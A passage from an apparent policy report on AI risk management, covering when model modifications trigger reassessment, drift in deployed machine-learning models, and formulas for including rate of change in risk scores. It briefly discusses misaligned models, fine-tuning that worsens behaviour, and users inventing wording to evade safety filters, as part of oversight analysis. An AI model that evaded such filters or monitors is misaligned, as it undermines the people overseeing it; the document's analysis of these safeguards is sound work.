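A developer's safety argument can also depend on what a model can access and who can use it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes two such possible claims: that a misaligned model can't cause harm because it lacks the necessary permissions and output channels, and that the people with access to a model won't misuse it. Adding a tool can undermine the first claim, and releasing the model publicly can undermine the second, even if the model's test results don't change.

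### Deciding which changes are big enough

Because so many of these steps result from a decision, a rule can require a new assessment before anyone makes the change. But developers and their customers change prompts and settings constantly, so the rule also has to exempt most changes.

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, if the company's existing report on safeguards doesn't cover the resulting risks. Its examples include significant new features, as well as the changes described earlier. Under its separate governance framework for European and Californian law, OpenAI may update a model's report if integrating the model into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. Neither rule sets a minimum cost for a change, so both can cover a cheap change with a large effect.

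OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still leaves some gaps. It concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so it wouldn't cover fraud at one accountancy firm. It also ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the "High" threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Fine-tuning like Betley's could make behaviour much worse without raising capability. The risk is limited because the exemption covers only models that OpenAI has already judged not to have highly dangerous capabilities, but a behaviour test would take little effort to add.

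Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

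The threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning at 1 per cent of the original compute would use 3 × 10²³, or 3 per cent of the threshold. Teaching the model to use tools at Toolformer's 0.1 per cent would use 3 × 10²², or 0.3 per cent of the threshold. Prompts, scaffolds and new permissions use no training compute, so they could never reach the threshold.

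| Cheap change | Main effect | OpenAI's rules | One-third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes a better scaffold | More capability | OpenAI watches for new techniques and reassesses as needed | Not met |
| A developer fine-tunes a model on 6,000 examples of flawed code | Worse behaviour | Usually exempt if the model was below "High" and capability hasn't risen much | Not met |
| OpenAI gives an existing model a payment tool | Wider access | Covered if it could lead to severe harm that existing reports don't address | Not met |

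The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk, so the company that makes the modification should take on the duties. That makes sense for large modifications, but the experiments by Qi and Betley show that small ones can also have effects that are hard to foresee.

The criterion has practical advantages. A company can calculate its compute before it starts, and a relative threshold treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. The criterion also spares thousands of businesses from legal duties over minor changes. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and expects the number to grow.

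The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Regulators could therefore still treat a cheap modification as significant. But the FAQ also says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so few would expect to become one after a small fine-tuning job.

A company may still be responsible for a modified model if the modification doesn't meet the threshold. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that responsibility stays with the original provider unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The original provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), but the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life.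 A company that builds a model into a product may also have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems. Small modifications by customers are the weak point, because the original provider might be responsible for a change it doesn't know about.

Critics object to relying on training compute at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that inference compute and scaffolding have made it "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to avoid training-compute thresholds, including the use of unusually large amounts of inference compute. Training compute can still be a useful first filter for new models, as Koessler and colleagues suggested, but it is a poor one for modifications, because the changes that use the least compute can matter most. Running a short standard set of capability and behaviour tests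 before and after a modification would measure the change more directly.

A released model can become more dangerous without any decision by its developer or the developer's customers. If someone publishes a new way around refusals, every model it works on becomes more dangerous that day. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies and regulators consider when to re-evaluate released systems after such a discovery, after a large post-release gain in capability, or when a skilled new malicious group appears.

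Testing every old model whenever a new technique appears would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained on similar amounts of compute and data, then testing the technique on one representative of each group. They say researchers still need to establish whether similar models respond alike. The approach might work reasonably well for capability but looks less promising for behaviour, since fine-tuning on the same flawed code affected some of Betley's models much more than others.

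## What model drift in deployed machine learning shows

A model can drift even if nobody fine-tunes it or gives it new tools, because the world around it changes. Engineers have studied drift mostly in ordinary machine-learning models, such as those that score loan applications or warn nurses about sick patients. These models are much simpler than a frontier AI agent, but they are a good place to look for evidence on how fast deployed systems change, because banks and hospitals have used them for years and can usually compare each prediction with what happened.

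### Three kinds of drift

A model of this kind predicts an outcome from a set of inputs. It might use a patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. When US hospitals cancelled elective surgery in early 2020, the remaining patients were sicker on average. A sepsis model could have been right about every patient and still raised alerts for a much larger share of them.

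Label shift occurs when outcomes become more or less common but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* tested a model on a year of later claims. Insurers denied 44.8 per cent of them in the first month but 33.0 per cent over all twelve months. If denied claims still look the same as before, the model will predict too many denials but still rank claims well by risk of denial.

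Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the COVID-19 pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and sepsis, so a model trained on earlier data made wrong predictions for some patients.

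Real cases often mix the three, and a falling score doesn't show which is responsible. The insurance model's PR-AUC, a common performance measure, fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over the year. PR-AUC depends on how common denials are, and much of the decline came from insurers denying fewer claims. ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random denied claim above a random paid one, doesn't depend on how common denials are, and it fell by only 0.035.

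### The population stability index

Banks often look for drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of cases a model sees now with the mix it saw at launch. An analyst sorts the cases into groups and calculates the share in each group at both times. For each group, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results:

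PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose a bank sorts its loan applicants by income.

| Income | Share at launch | Share now | Change | ln(now ÷ launch) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.081** |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. The bank would therefore do nothing, although its share of low-income applicants has risen by half. These thresholds are conventions, and they vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2.

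Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these levels have no statistical justification, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of cases and groups. Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out a better test in 2021. For samples of *n* and *m* cases, the analyst multiplies the PSI by *nm*/(*n* + *m*) and compares the result with a standard statistical limit. With three groups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, that limit is 5.99.

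With 50 applicants in each sample, the bank's result is 2.0, so the shift could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, it is about 41, so the shift is almost certainly real. The rule of thumb treats both cases alike. It also gives many false alarms in small samples. With 50 applicants in each sample and no real change, the PSI would exceed 0.10 about 29 per cent of the time.

The calibrated test has the opposite weakness in very large samples, where it detects shifts too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the index also fails if a group is empty in one sample but not the other, because the formula then gives infinity.

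A PSI calculated on inputs can't detect pure concept drift. If the mix of applicants stays the same but a recession makes middle earners more likely to default, the PSI is zero. The bank has to wait for the defaults, which may take a year. Even monitors that use recent data lag a little, because they average over a period. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) used a 30-day window, which at first contains mostly scans from before the drift. The monitor missed the drift in 27 of the 479 windows counted from the day the drift began, but in none of the 449 counted from 30 days later.

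### How fast models get worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather forecasting, which gave 128 combinations. For each combination they simulated 20,000 launches, each time picking a random launch date, training the model on data from the year before, and testing it on data from a random later date. They then divided the later error by the error at launch.

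Performance degraded over time in 91 per cent of the combinations. That figure doesn't distinguish mild decline from severe, and the patterns of decline varied a lot. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, with no corresponding change in the data. In some, the typical error hardly grew but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, so an average would have looked reassuring. A few had errors that rose and fell every 365 days, even where the original data showed no visible seasonality.

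A good score at launch did not predict how quickly a model would decline. Vela and colleagues included only combinations of model and dataset in which the model initially explained roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outcome, yet performance changed very differently over time. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. The amount of drift in the data did not reliably predict decline either, since some models performed well despite large shifts.

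Later studies found a similarly wide range. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a model that classified questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than random guessing (0.5). By contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on Hong Kong patients from each year between 2008 and 2017 and tested them all on 2018 patients. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The Stack Exchange model's score fell about a hundred times as fast as the hospital model's.

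Small declines in performance can still matter to patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. An average can also hide a large decline in a small group. If accuracy stays at 90 per cent for nine-tenths of patients and falls to 60 per cent for the rest, overall accuracy falls only to 87 per cent. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore developed a method for finding the groups with the largest declines.

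*Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that large language models, even ones such as GPT-4 and Gemini, also commonly perform worse on data from after their training period, and that frequently retraining such models would cost too much. Retraining is also only a partial remedy. When researchers retrained the Stack Exchange model every quarter, its score jumped to about 0.80 each time but was generally between 0.65 and 0.70. Tests run only just after retraining would therefore have greatly overstated its usual performance.

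*Validation is not enough* criticises hospitals and regulators for treating a test before launch as proof that a model will stay reliable. Vela and colleagues recommend adding an ageing test, in which a developer trains a model on old data and measures how its error grows on later data. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses a similar test and averages each model's score at a given age over many training dates, so that one unusually hard year doesn't distort the result. Before launch, these tests can measure how fast a model's performance changes with age, which a single score can't do, but they assume that the data will keep changing in roughly the way it did in the past.

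### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

That assumption failed in the spring of 2020. Many US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

In each of the eight weeks before the first case, the model flagged 9 or 10 per cent of patients a day. Three weeks after the first case it flagged 21 per cent, and a week later 23 per cent. An analyst who had measured the rate of change just before the pandemic would have found almost no change and forecast that this would continue.

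Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but the number of daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. Cancelled operations explain only part of this. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the share with alerts would have risen to about 14 per cent, but the total number of alerts wouldn't have risen. The hospitals must also have had more patients whose condition triggered alerts.

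Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were accurate, so it's unclear from their data how much of the increase was covariate shift and how much was concept drift. The difference may not have mattered much to the nurses. Even correct alerts are disruptive if staff can't keep up with them, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not for a virus.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital had a committee with the authority to switch the model off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report such problems. They also list slower causes of drift, including new scanners, software updates and changes in how insurers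 pay for a diagnosis. A hospital can plan for many of these changes because someone knows about them in advance.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A sharp change in a model's output does not necessarily show that the model has lost an ability, as a dispute about GPT-4 illustrates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

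All 500 numbers in that first test were prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so each did well on one set and badly on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed only which answer the model tended to guess.

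Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 composites.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first version of the study) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites, asked to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same numbers, not asked to reason | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Average length of answer when asked to reason | 638 characters | 4 characters |

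The new results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the June version, which called nearly 99 per cent of the numbers composite. But the March version's score of 84 per cent is too high for a model that always guesses "prime", because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on a balanced test. If the March version got about 98 per cent of the primes right, as in the first test, it must also have got about 70 per cent of the composites right.

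The two teams used different composite numbers, which probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't take a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites when it reasoned step by step, but there is little evidence that it could recognise hard ones.

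The June version mostly no longer reasoned when asked to, which is a change in behaviour. To show that it had also lost a capability, researchers would have to try hard to get it to reason and find that it still did worse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a loss was unlikely, because a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which OpenAI wouldn't have repeated, while later fine-tuning mainly brings them out or suppresses them. That view was reasonable in 2023, but it is less convincing now that reinforcement learning after pretraining accounts for so much of the progress in reasoning.

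A business that relied on the March version's answers would have had the same problem whether the later version had lost an ability or only changed its behavior. The distinction matters much more for dangerous capabilities, because a model that has only started refusing still has the ability.

### Bank supervisors and the FDA

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to watch for drift. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their best-known guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under SR 26-2, a bank validates a model, generally before first using it, then compares its predictions with real outcomes and checks whether changes in customers, products or markets have made it less reliable. If performance falls too far, the bank may need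 to adjust or rebuild the model.

SR 26-2 bases a model's risk on features such as complexity and data quality, together with how much the bank relies on the model and for what purpose. It doesn't include a score for the rate of change, so two equally complex credit models with the same use would get the same rating even if one became unreliable within months and the other lasted for years. Change affects the schedule instead. A bank decides how often to validate a model based partly on how often and how much the model changes, and how often to report on monitoring based partly on whether new data or methods have become available.

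The new guidance isn't enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although rapid change might have been a reason to monitor them more closely. Banks still have to choose their own controls for these systems, and KPMG (2026) reports that the supervisors plan to ask for information on such models.

A manufacturer of medical AI normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes along with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing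 and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts.

Suppose a company sells software that finds hip fractures on X-rays and wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. This is sensible, since Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that had come to rely on particular scanners. The company's update plan might require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of fractures and raise false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy hips. A version that found 96 per cent with 8 per cent false alarms could go straight to hospitals, but one that found only 93 per cent could not. A version that also looked for bone tumours would be excluded too, because that would be a new use.

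The FDA asks manufacturers to state how often they expect to update a device, such as once a year or continuously. This is the closest either institution comes to recording a rate, but it measures how often the software changes, not how much its risk changes. The FDA doesn't turn this frequency into a score. Its main protection is to limit what can change and require a test of each change, however frequent the changes are.

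An AI developer could use this approach for model updates, but it would also need to set maximum scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The FDA's criteria are mostly minimum standards, because a medical device becomes unsafe when it does its job badly. Under minimum standards alone, an update that made a frontier model much better at both writing software and breaking into networks would pass.

### Where the comparison breaks down

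Drift usually makes a model worse at a task people care about and measure. Nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts within weeks, and an insurance company eventually learns which claims it denied. A gain in dangerous capability makes a model better at something most of its users never try, so they have no reason to complain. They may well be pleased, because the model has also improved at their own work.

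Developers of frontier models also have very little outcome data. A hospital can check thousands of sepsis predictions a month, but a developer has to think of a test for a dangerous capability and then run it. The high proportion of models that degrade in Vela's experiments therefore gives almost no indication of how often, or how quickly, frontier models become more dangerous.

Developers can monitor what users ask for, but the standard alarm levels would be a poor guide. Suppose requests for help with hacking rise from 1 per cent of the total to 3 per cent. With only two groups, hacking and everything else, the PSI is about 0.02, far below the first alarm level of 0.10, so a threefold increase in the most worrying requests would count as "little change". A developer would do better to track hacking requests separately.

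The comparison works best for safeguards. The filters that block dangerous requests are often machine-learning models themselves, and people keep inventing new wording to get past them, so a filter can become less effective as a fraud detector does. In the earlier example, a filter blocked 99 per cent of the dangerous answers a model would otherwise give, and users got useful answers to 0.6 per cent of dangerous questions. If the filter's success rate fell to 90 per cent, they would get answers to 6 per cent, a tenfold increase with no change in the model's capabilities. Unlike a future attack, this decline is fairly easy to measure, because the developer can collect new evasion methods and test the filter against them every week.

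Developers may also have less power to respond than Michigan's hospital did. The hospital could pause the sepsis model because its staff could still diagnose sepsis without it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though customers who depend on it will object. It can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published, however good its monitoring is.

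## Ways to put rate into a risk score

The easiest way for a company with a risk matrix to include the rate of capability change is to have assessors score it and combine that score with the ones for likelihood and severity. The company could also leave the risk score unchanged and report the rate separately.

### Adding speed or multiplying by it

Wolters Kluwer's *What is risk velocity and should you track it?* (2021), an article from an information and software company, describes two formulas that risk professionals have proposed. One multiplies likelihood by impact and then adds a score for velocity, which here means speed of onset. A risk rated 4 for both likelihood and impact starts at 16, and its final score is 17 if the impact would take weeks to months, 18 for days to weeks and 19 for hours to days. A framework could use the same formula with a score for how fast a risk is changing.

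Adding a speed score of up to 3 points affects small risk scores proportionally more than large ones. Three points raise a score of 1 to 4, but a score of 20 only to 23. The total can also fall between the bands of an existing matrix. On the NPSA's grid, high risks end at 12 and extreme ones begin at 15, because no two ratings from 1 to 5 multiply to 13 or 14. A risk of 12 with a speed of 2 would score 14, which isn't in any band.

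The other formula adds velocity to likelihood and multiplies the sum by impact. This sensibly gives speed more weight when the harm would be severe, but it treats speed as a kind of likelihood. If both scales run from 1 to 5, a rare event that would strike immediately (1 + 5) gets the same score as an equally severe event that is almost certain but would take over a year to have any effect (5 + 1).

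A framework could also multiply all three ratings. Suppose it rates speed from 1 to 3. A risk that scores 16 on the matrix and 2 for speed gets 32, and one that scores 10 and 3 gets 30. If a committee then relabels the top speed from 3 to 4, the second risk gets 40 and moves into first place, although neither risk has changed.

The ranking changes because the ratings are ordinal, meaning they only put things in order. A speed of 3 is faster than a speed of 2, but not necessarily one and a half times as fast, so 1, 2 and 4 would be equally good labels. The additive formula is less sensitive to the choice of labels. The committee would have to relabel the top speed as 9 before the second risk overtook the first.

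Multiplying can also give speed far too much weight. An almost certain catastrophe that isn't changing scores 25 × 1 = 25. A moderate harm that is merely possible but changing fast scores 9 × 3 = 27, so it would get attention first.

Multiplying by a speed term is legitimate if the term is measured. If a hazard rate doubles every three months, its average is about 1.1 times today's level over the next month, 2.2 times over six months, and 5.4 times over a year. An assessor can multiply today's expected loss by any of these figures, but the right one depends on the date of the next review, so no single number for "fast" works for every system. If the likelihood rating is already a forecast, the right multiplier is 1, because anything higher would count the rise twice.

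### Risk matrices and the car industry

Likelihood and severity ratings are usually ordinal too, so multiplying them is questionable even without a speed rating. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (e.g. less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes gives the smaller risk the higher rating.

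Suppose a simple matrix rates likelihood and loss as low or high, with the dividing lines at a 50 per cent chance and a $50 million loss. A risk with a 40 per cent chance of a $40 million loss is low on both, although its expected loss is $16 million. A risk with a 70 per cent chance of a $5 million loss ranks higher because its likelihood is high, but its expected loss is only $3.5 million.

If the most likely harms tend to be the least severe, such mistakes can become so common that the matrix does worse than ranking the risks at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's result, points out that this pattern is quite common, since many organisations face frequent small problems and rare large ones.

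Multiplying by speed could cause a similar problem. A new AI system with few users and permissions can become ten times as risky in a few months, while the risk from a widely used one has less room to grow. If the smallest risks usually change fastest, they would often rank above larger, steadier ones.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including arithmetic on ranks, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Such methods would solve the relabelling problem, but they aren't yet practical for many AI risks because nobody has reliable probabilities to put in.

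In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a part or process could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The car industry multiplied these ratings into a "risk priority number" for decades before finding a compromise. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two failures that both score 240. One can kill a customer and has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. The other can only cause minor annoyance and has ratings of 3, 8 and 10.

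The industry partly fixed this by requiring attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), a manual from the American car industry body AIAG for suppliers to Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, advised against using the product as the main measure of risk or setting thresholds on it. In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the product with a table. According to *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a set of AIAG slides, the table gives each of the 1,000 combinations of the three ratings a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity has the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, has since included the method in its own standard.

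Quality Digest gives the example of a drilling process rated 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection. An automatic check that stops the drill when a part is out of place improves the detection rating to 2. The old score, which multiplies the three ratings, would fall from 448 to 112, but the priority in the new table stays high because workers still misplace parts as often as before. It becomes low only once the factory also makes misplacement much rarer.

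Curtis and Carey describe a simpler version of the same idea for corporate risks. Some companies rank an extreme but only possible risk above a moderate but frequent one, although impact times likelihood is 15 for both. An AI framework could treat rate similarly, with one instruction for each combination of risk level (low, medium or high) and direction (falling, steady or rising). It would need only nine instructions, such as "measure a low but rising risk again within a month". People would still have to argue about each instruction, but they would be debating what to do rather than labels.

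### NVIDIA's formula

At least one AI company does put a form of speed into a formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Assessors rate frequency from 1 to 4 and each of the other four factors 0.5, 1 or 2, which gives a total between 1 and 64. For speed of onset, a gradual harm gets 0.5, a rapid one 1 and an instantaneous one 2. This is speed of onset in the corporate sense, so the formula has no term for how fast a model's capabilities or risks are changing.

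This formula calculates severity by adding duration and speed of onset, and doesn't rate how many people are hurt or how badly. A permanent harm that develops gradually gets 2 + 0.5 and a brief one that strikes instantly gets 0.5 + 2, so slow, irreversible lung damage could score the same as a momentary power cut. NVIDIA's earlier screening, which sorts products by use, capabilities and autonomy, partly compensates for this, but it is not part of the score.

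Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation, which scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. They credit one of the safeguards, a limit on how many requests users can make, with slowing the onset. That is reasonable, since the limit gives people more time to notice a campaign. But the published ratings can't produce a score of 49, because the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48.

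*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It quoted NVIDIA's formula but gave it 0 per cent for having a precisely defined methodology, because it was unclear how assessors arrive at the ratings. That seems a little harsh, since NVIDIA published its scales, but they don't define "rapid" in minutes or days.

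NVIDIA deals with change outside the formula. It reviews assessments periodically and repeats them if, for example, the technology matures, someone significantly modifies a component, or the operating conditions change.

### Reporting rate beside the score

To compare the alternatives, suppose an insurance company has an AI agent that can pay small claims without staff approval. The company estimates the annual chance that organised fraudsters will use the agent to steal $2 million. The estimate was 1 per cent six months ago and 2 per cent three months ago, and it is now 4 per cent. The company won't accept more than 10 per cent. It rates the likelihood as possible (3) and the severity as major (4), so the score is 12. It normally reviews its risks every six months. A reassessment takes two weeks, and better fraud checks would take three months to build.

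The company could put a *flag* beside the score, such as an arrow pointing up. This takes almost no work and requires no arithmetic on ranks. Georgetown University and Curtis and Carey similarly keep speed of onset separate. But an arrow doesn't show how much time is left. If the company's rule is to reassess any high risk that is rising within a month, it could start the reassessment after one month, finish two weeks later, and have the fraud checks ready after four and a half months.

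That would be slightly too late. If the risk keeps doubling every three months, it will reach the limit in about four months. This figure, the *time until the threshold*, is the easiest to act on, because the company can subtract the three months it needs to build the fraud checks and see that it has to start within a month.

An *expiry date* makes someone reassess the risk before it is too late. The company can rely on today's assessment for only two weeks, after allowing time for the reassessment and the fraud checks. It could enforce the date by revoking the agent's permission to make payments if nobody has started a reassessment by then. An expiry date also works for risks that have not been given a probability, such as help with biological weapons. A developer can calculate the date from the model's distance to a capability threshold, or set a shorter period for models that are improving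 quickly.

The company could also report a *forecast range* for the next six months. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies state the risk they will accept, preferably as a probability and severity per unit of time, such as a maximum chance of a given economic loss per year. For harms that are hard to price, it suggests a maximum probability for a described scenario. The company could then compare a forecast in the same units directly with its limit.

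Suppose the company thinks the doubling time is probably three months but could be anywhere from two to six. In six months, the annual chance of the fraud will then be between 8 and 32 per cent, with 16 per cent most likely. The expected loss from the fraud over those six months is $87,000, with a range of $58,000 to $135,000, compared with $40,000 if the chance stayed at today's level. If the doubling time is two months rather than three, the risk will reach the limit in 2.6 months, before the fraud checks could be ready even if work began today. The company should therefore have staff approve payments until the checks are ready.

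### CENTRY and continual estimates

A company that could measure its risk after every payment might not need to score the rate. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical system that updates its risk estimates after each interaction. It monitors what an AI system receives and does, without access to its internal workings, and attributes the risk to the data, the hardware and the model, rating each from 0 to 1.

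CENTRY first predicts the next interaction, then measures how surprising the real one was and updates its estimates. It acts on the ratings rather than the surprise, because a surprising interaction isn't necessarily dangerous. If a rating is too high, CENTRY might switch to a safer model, reduce the available computation or require human approval for risky actions.

In CENTRY, the current ratings alone determine each intervention, so nobody has to rate how fast each risk is changing. The rate still affects interventions indirectly. CENTRY chooses its rules for intervening partly by forecasting the chance that each risk will exceed its limit over a set number of future interactions, and those forecasts depend on a learned model of how the risks change.

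Banerjee and Raju prove guarantees for these methods, but the conditions are demanding. If the insurance company wants at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding any limit over 1,000 interactions, and divides that equally among three sources of risk and 1,000 steps, each source gets about 0.0017 per cent per step. CENTRY can't underestimate probabilities by more than that, which would be very hard to check for a rare fraud.

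CENTRY also assumes that the risks change more slowly than the interactions. One theorem guarantees that the average shortfall between its interventions and the best possible ones at each moment shrinks towards zero, but only if the best intervention doesn't change too much over time. If the number of interactions quadruples, the total change in the best intervention must be less than double what it was. The guarantee therefore weakens when the situation changes abruptly or keeps changing quickly, which is when a company most needs a warning.

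CENTRY also can't learn from interactions that haven't happened. If the insurance company raised the agent's payment limit from $500 to $50,000 overnight, the risk would rise sharply before the first large payment. A dangerous ability that no user has tried would also produce little evidence. CENTRY is better suited to frequent, observable problems and to safeguards that a company can switch on immediately.

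### The decisions compared

The table's top speed rating is 3, and the insurance company starts work immediately on any extreme risk. NVIDIA's formula gives 16 if assessors rate the fraud as low in frequency, permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and uniform. CENTRY is set to intervene only when the estimated risk reaches the limit.

| Design | Result | Decision | Fraud checks ready |
|---|---|---|---|
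| Likelihood × severity | 12, high | Wait for the six-month review | Month 9.5 |
| NVIDIA's formula | 16 out of 64 | Wait for the six-month review | Month 9.5 |
| Score + speed | 15, extreme | Start building now | Month 3 |
| Score × speed | 36 out of 75 | Start building now, before dealing with any steady risk | Month 3 |
| Flag | 12, rising | Reassess within a month | Month 4.5 |
| Expiry date | 12, valid for two weeks | Reassess in two weeks | Month 4 |
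| Time until the threshold | 4 months | Start building within a month | Month 4 at the latest |
| Forecast range | 8 to 32 per cent a year in six months | Start building now, with staff approving payments | Month 3 |
| CENTRY | 4 per cent a year, updated continually | Require staff approval from month 4 and start building | Month 7 |

The two formulas with a speed rating lead to a good decision here, but partly by luck. With a likelihood of 2 instead of 3, the additive score would be 11 and the company would wait. Neither formula includes the limit or the time needed to build safeguards. If the fraud checks took six months instead of three, the scores would still be 15 and 36, even though the company would already be two months too late.

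The time until the threshold and the expiry date do depend on those facts, so they are better for deciding when to act. The forecast range is more useful for deciding whether to take temporary precautions. All three can be badly wrong if the rate estimate is wrong. The flag is a reasonable fallback when a company knows only the direction of change.

These comparisons use an invented case, and experience with older methods isn't much help. Cox found little rigorous research on whether even ordinary risk matrices improve decisions.

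None of the designs can predict a jump caused by a new permission, so an assessment should expire on a set date or when someone plans a significant change, whichever comes first. Quality Digest describes a similar rule for car manufacturers, who must reassess a process when they add anything new or different to it.

### Incentives

Once a score affects what a company may release, staff have a reason to improve the score instead of the product. Six Sigma Kaizen, a training website, says that teams using the old risk priority number learned to choose ratings that gave an acceptable score. It offers no data, but the problem is plausible for any score made by multiplying subjective ratings.

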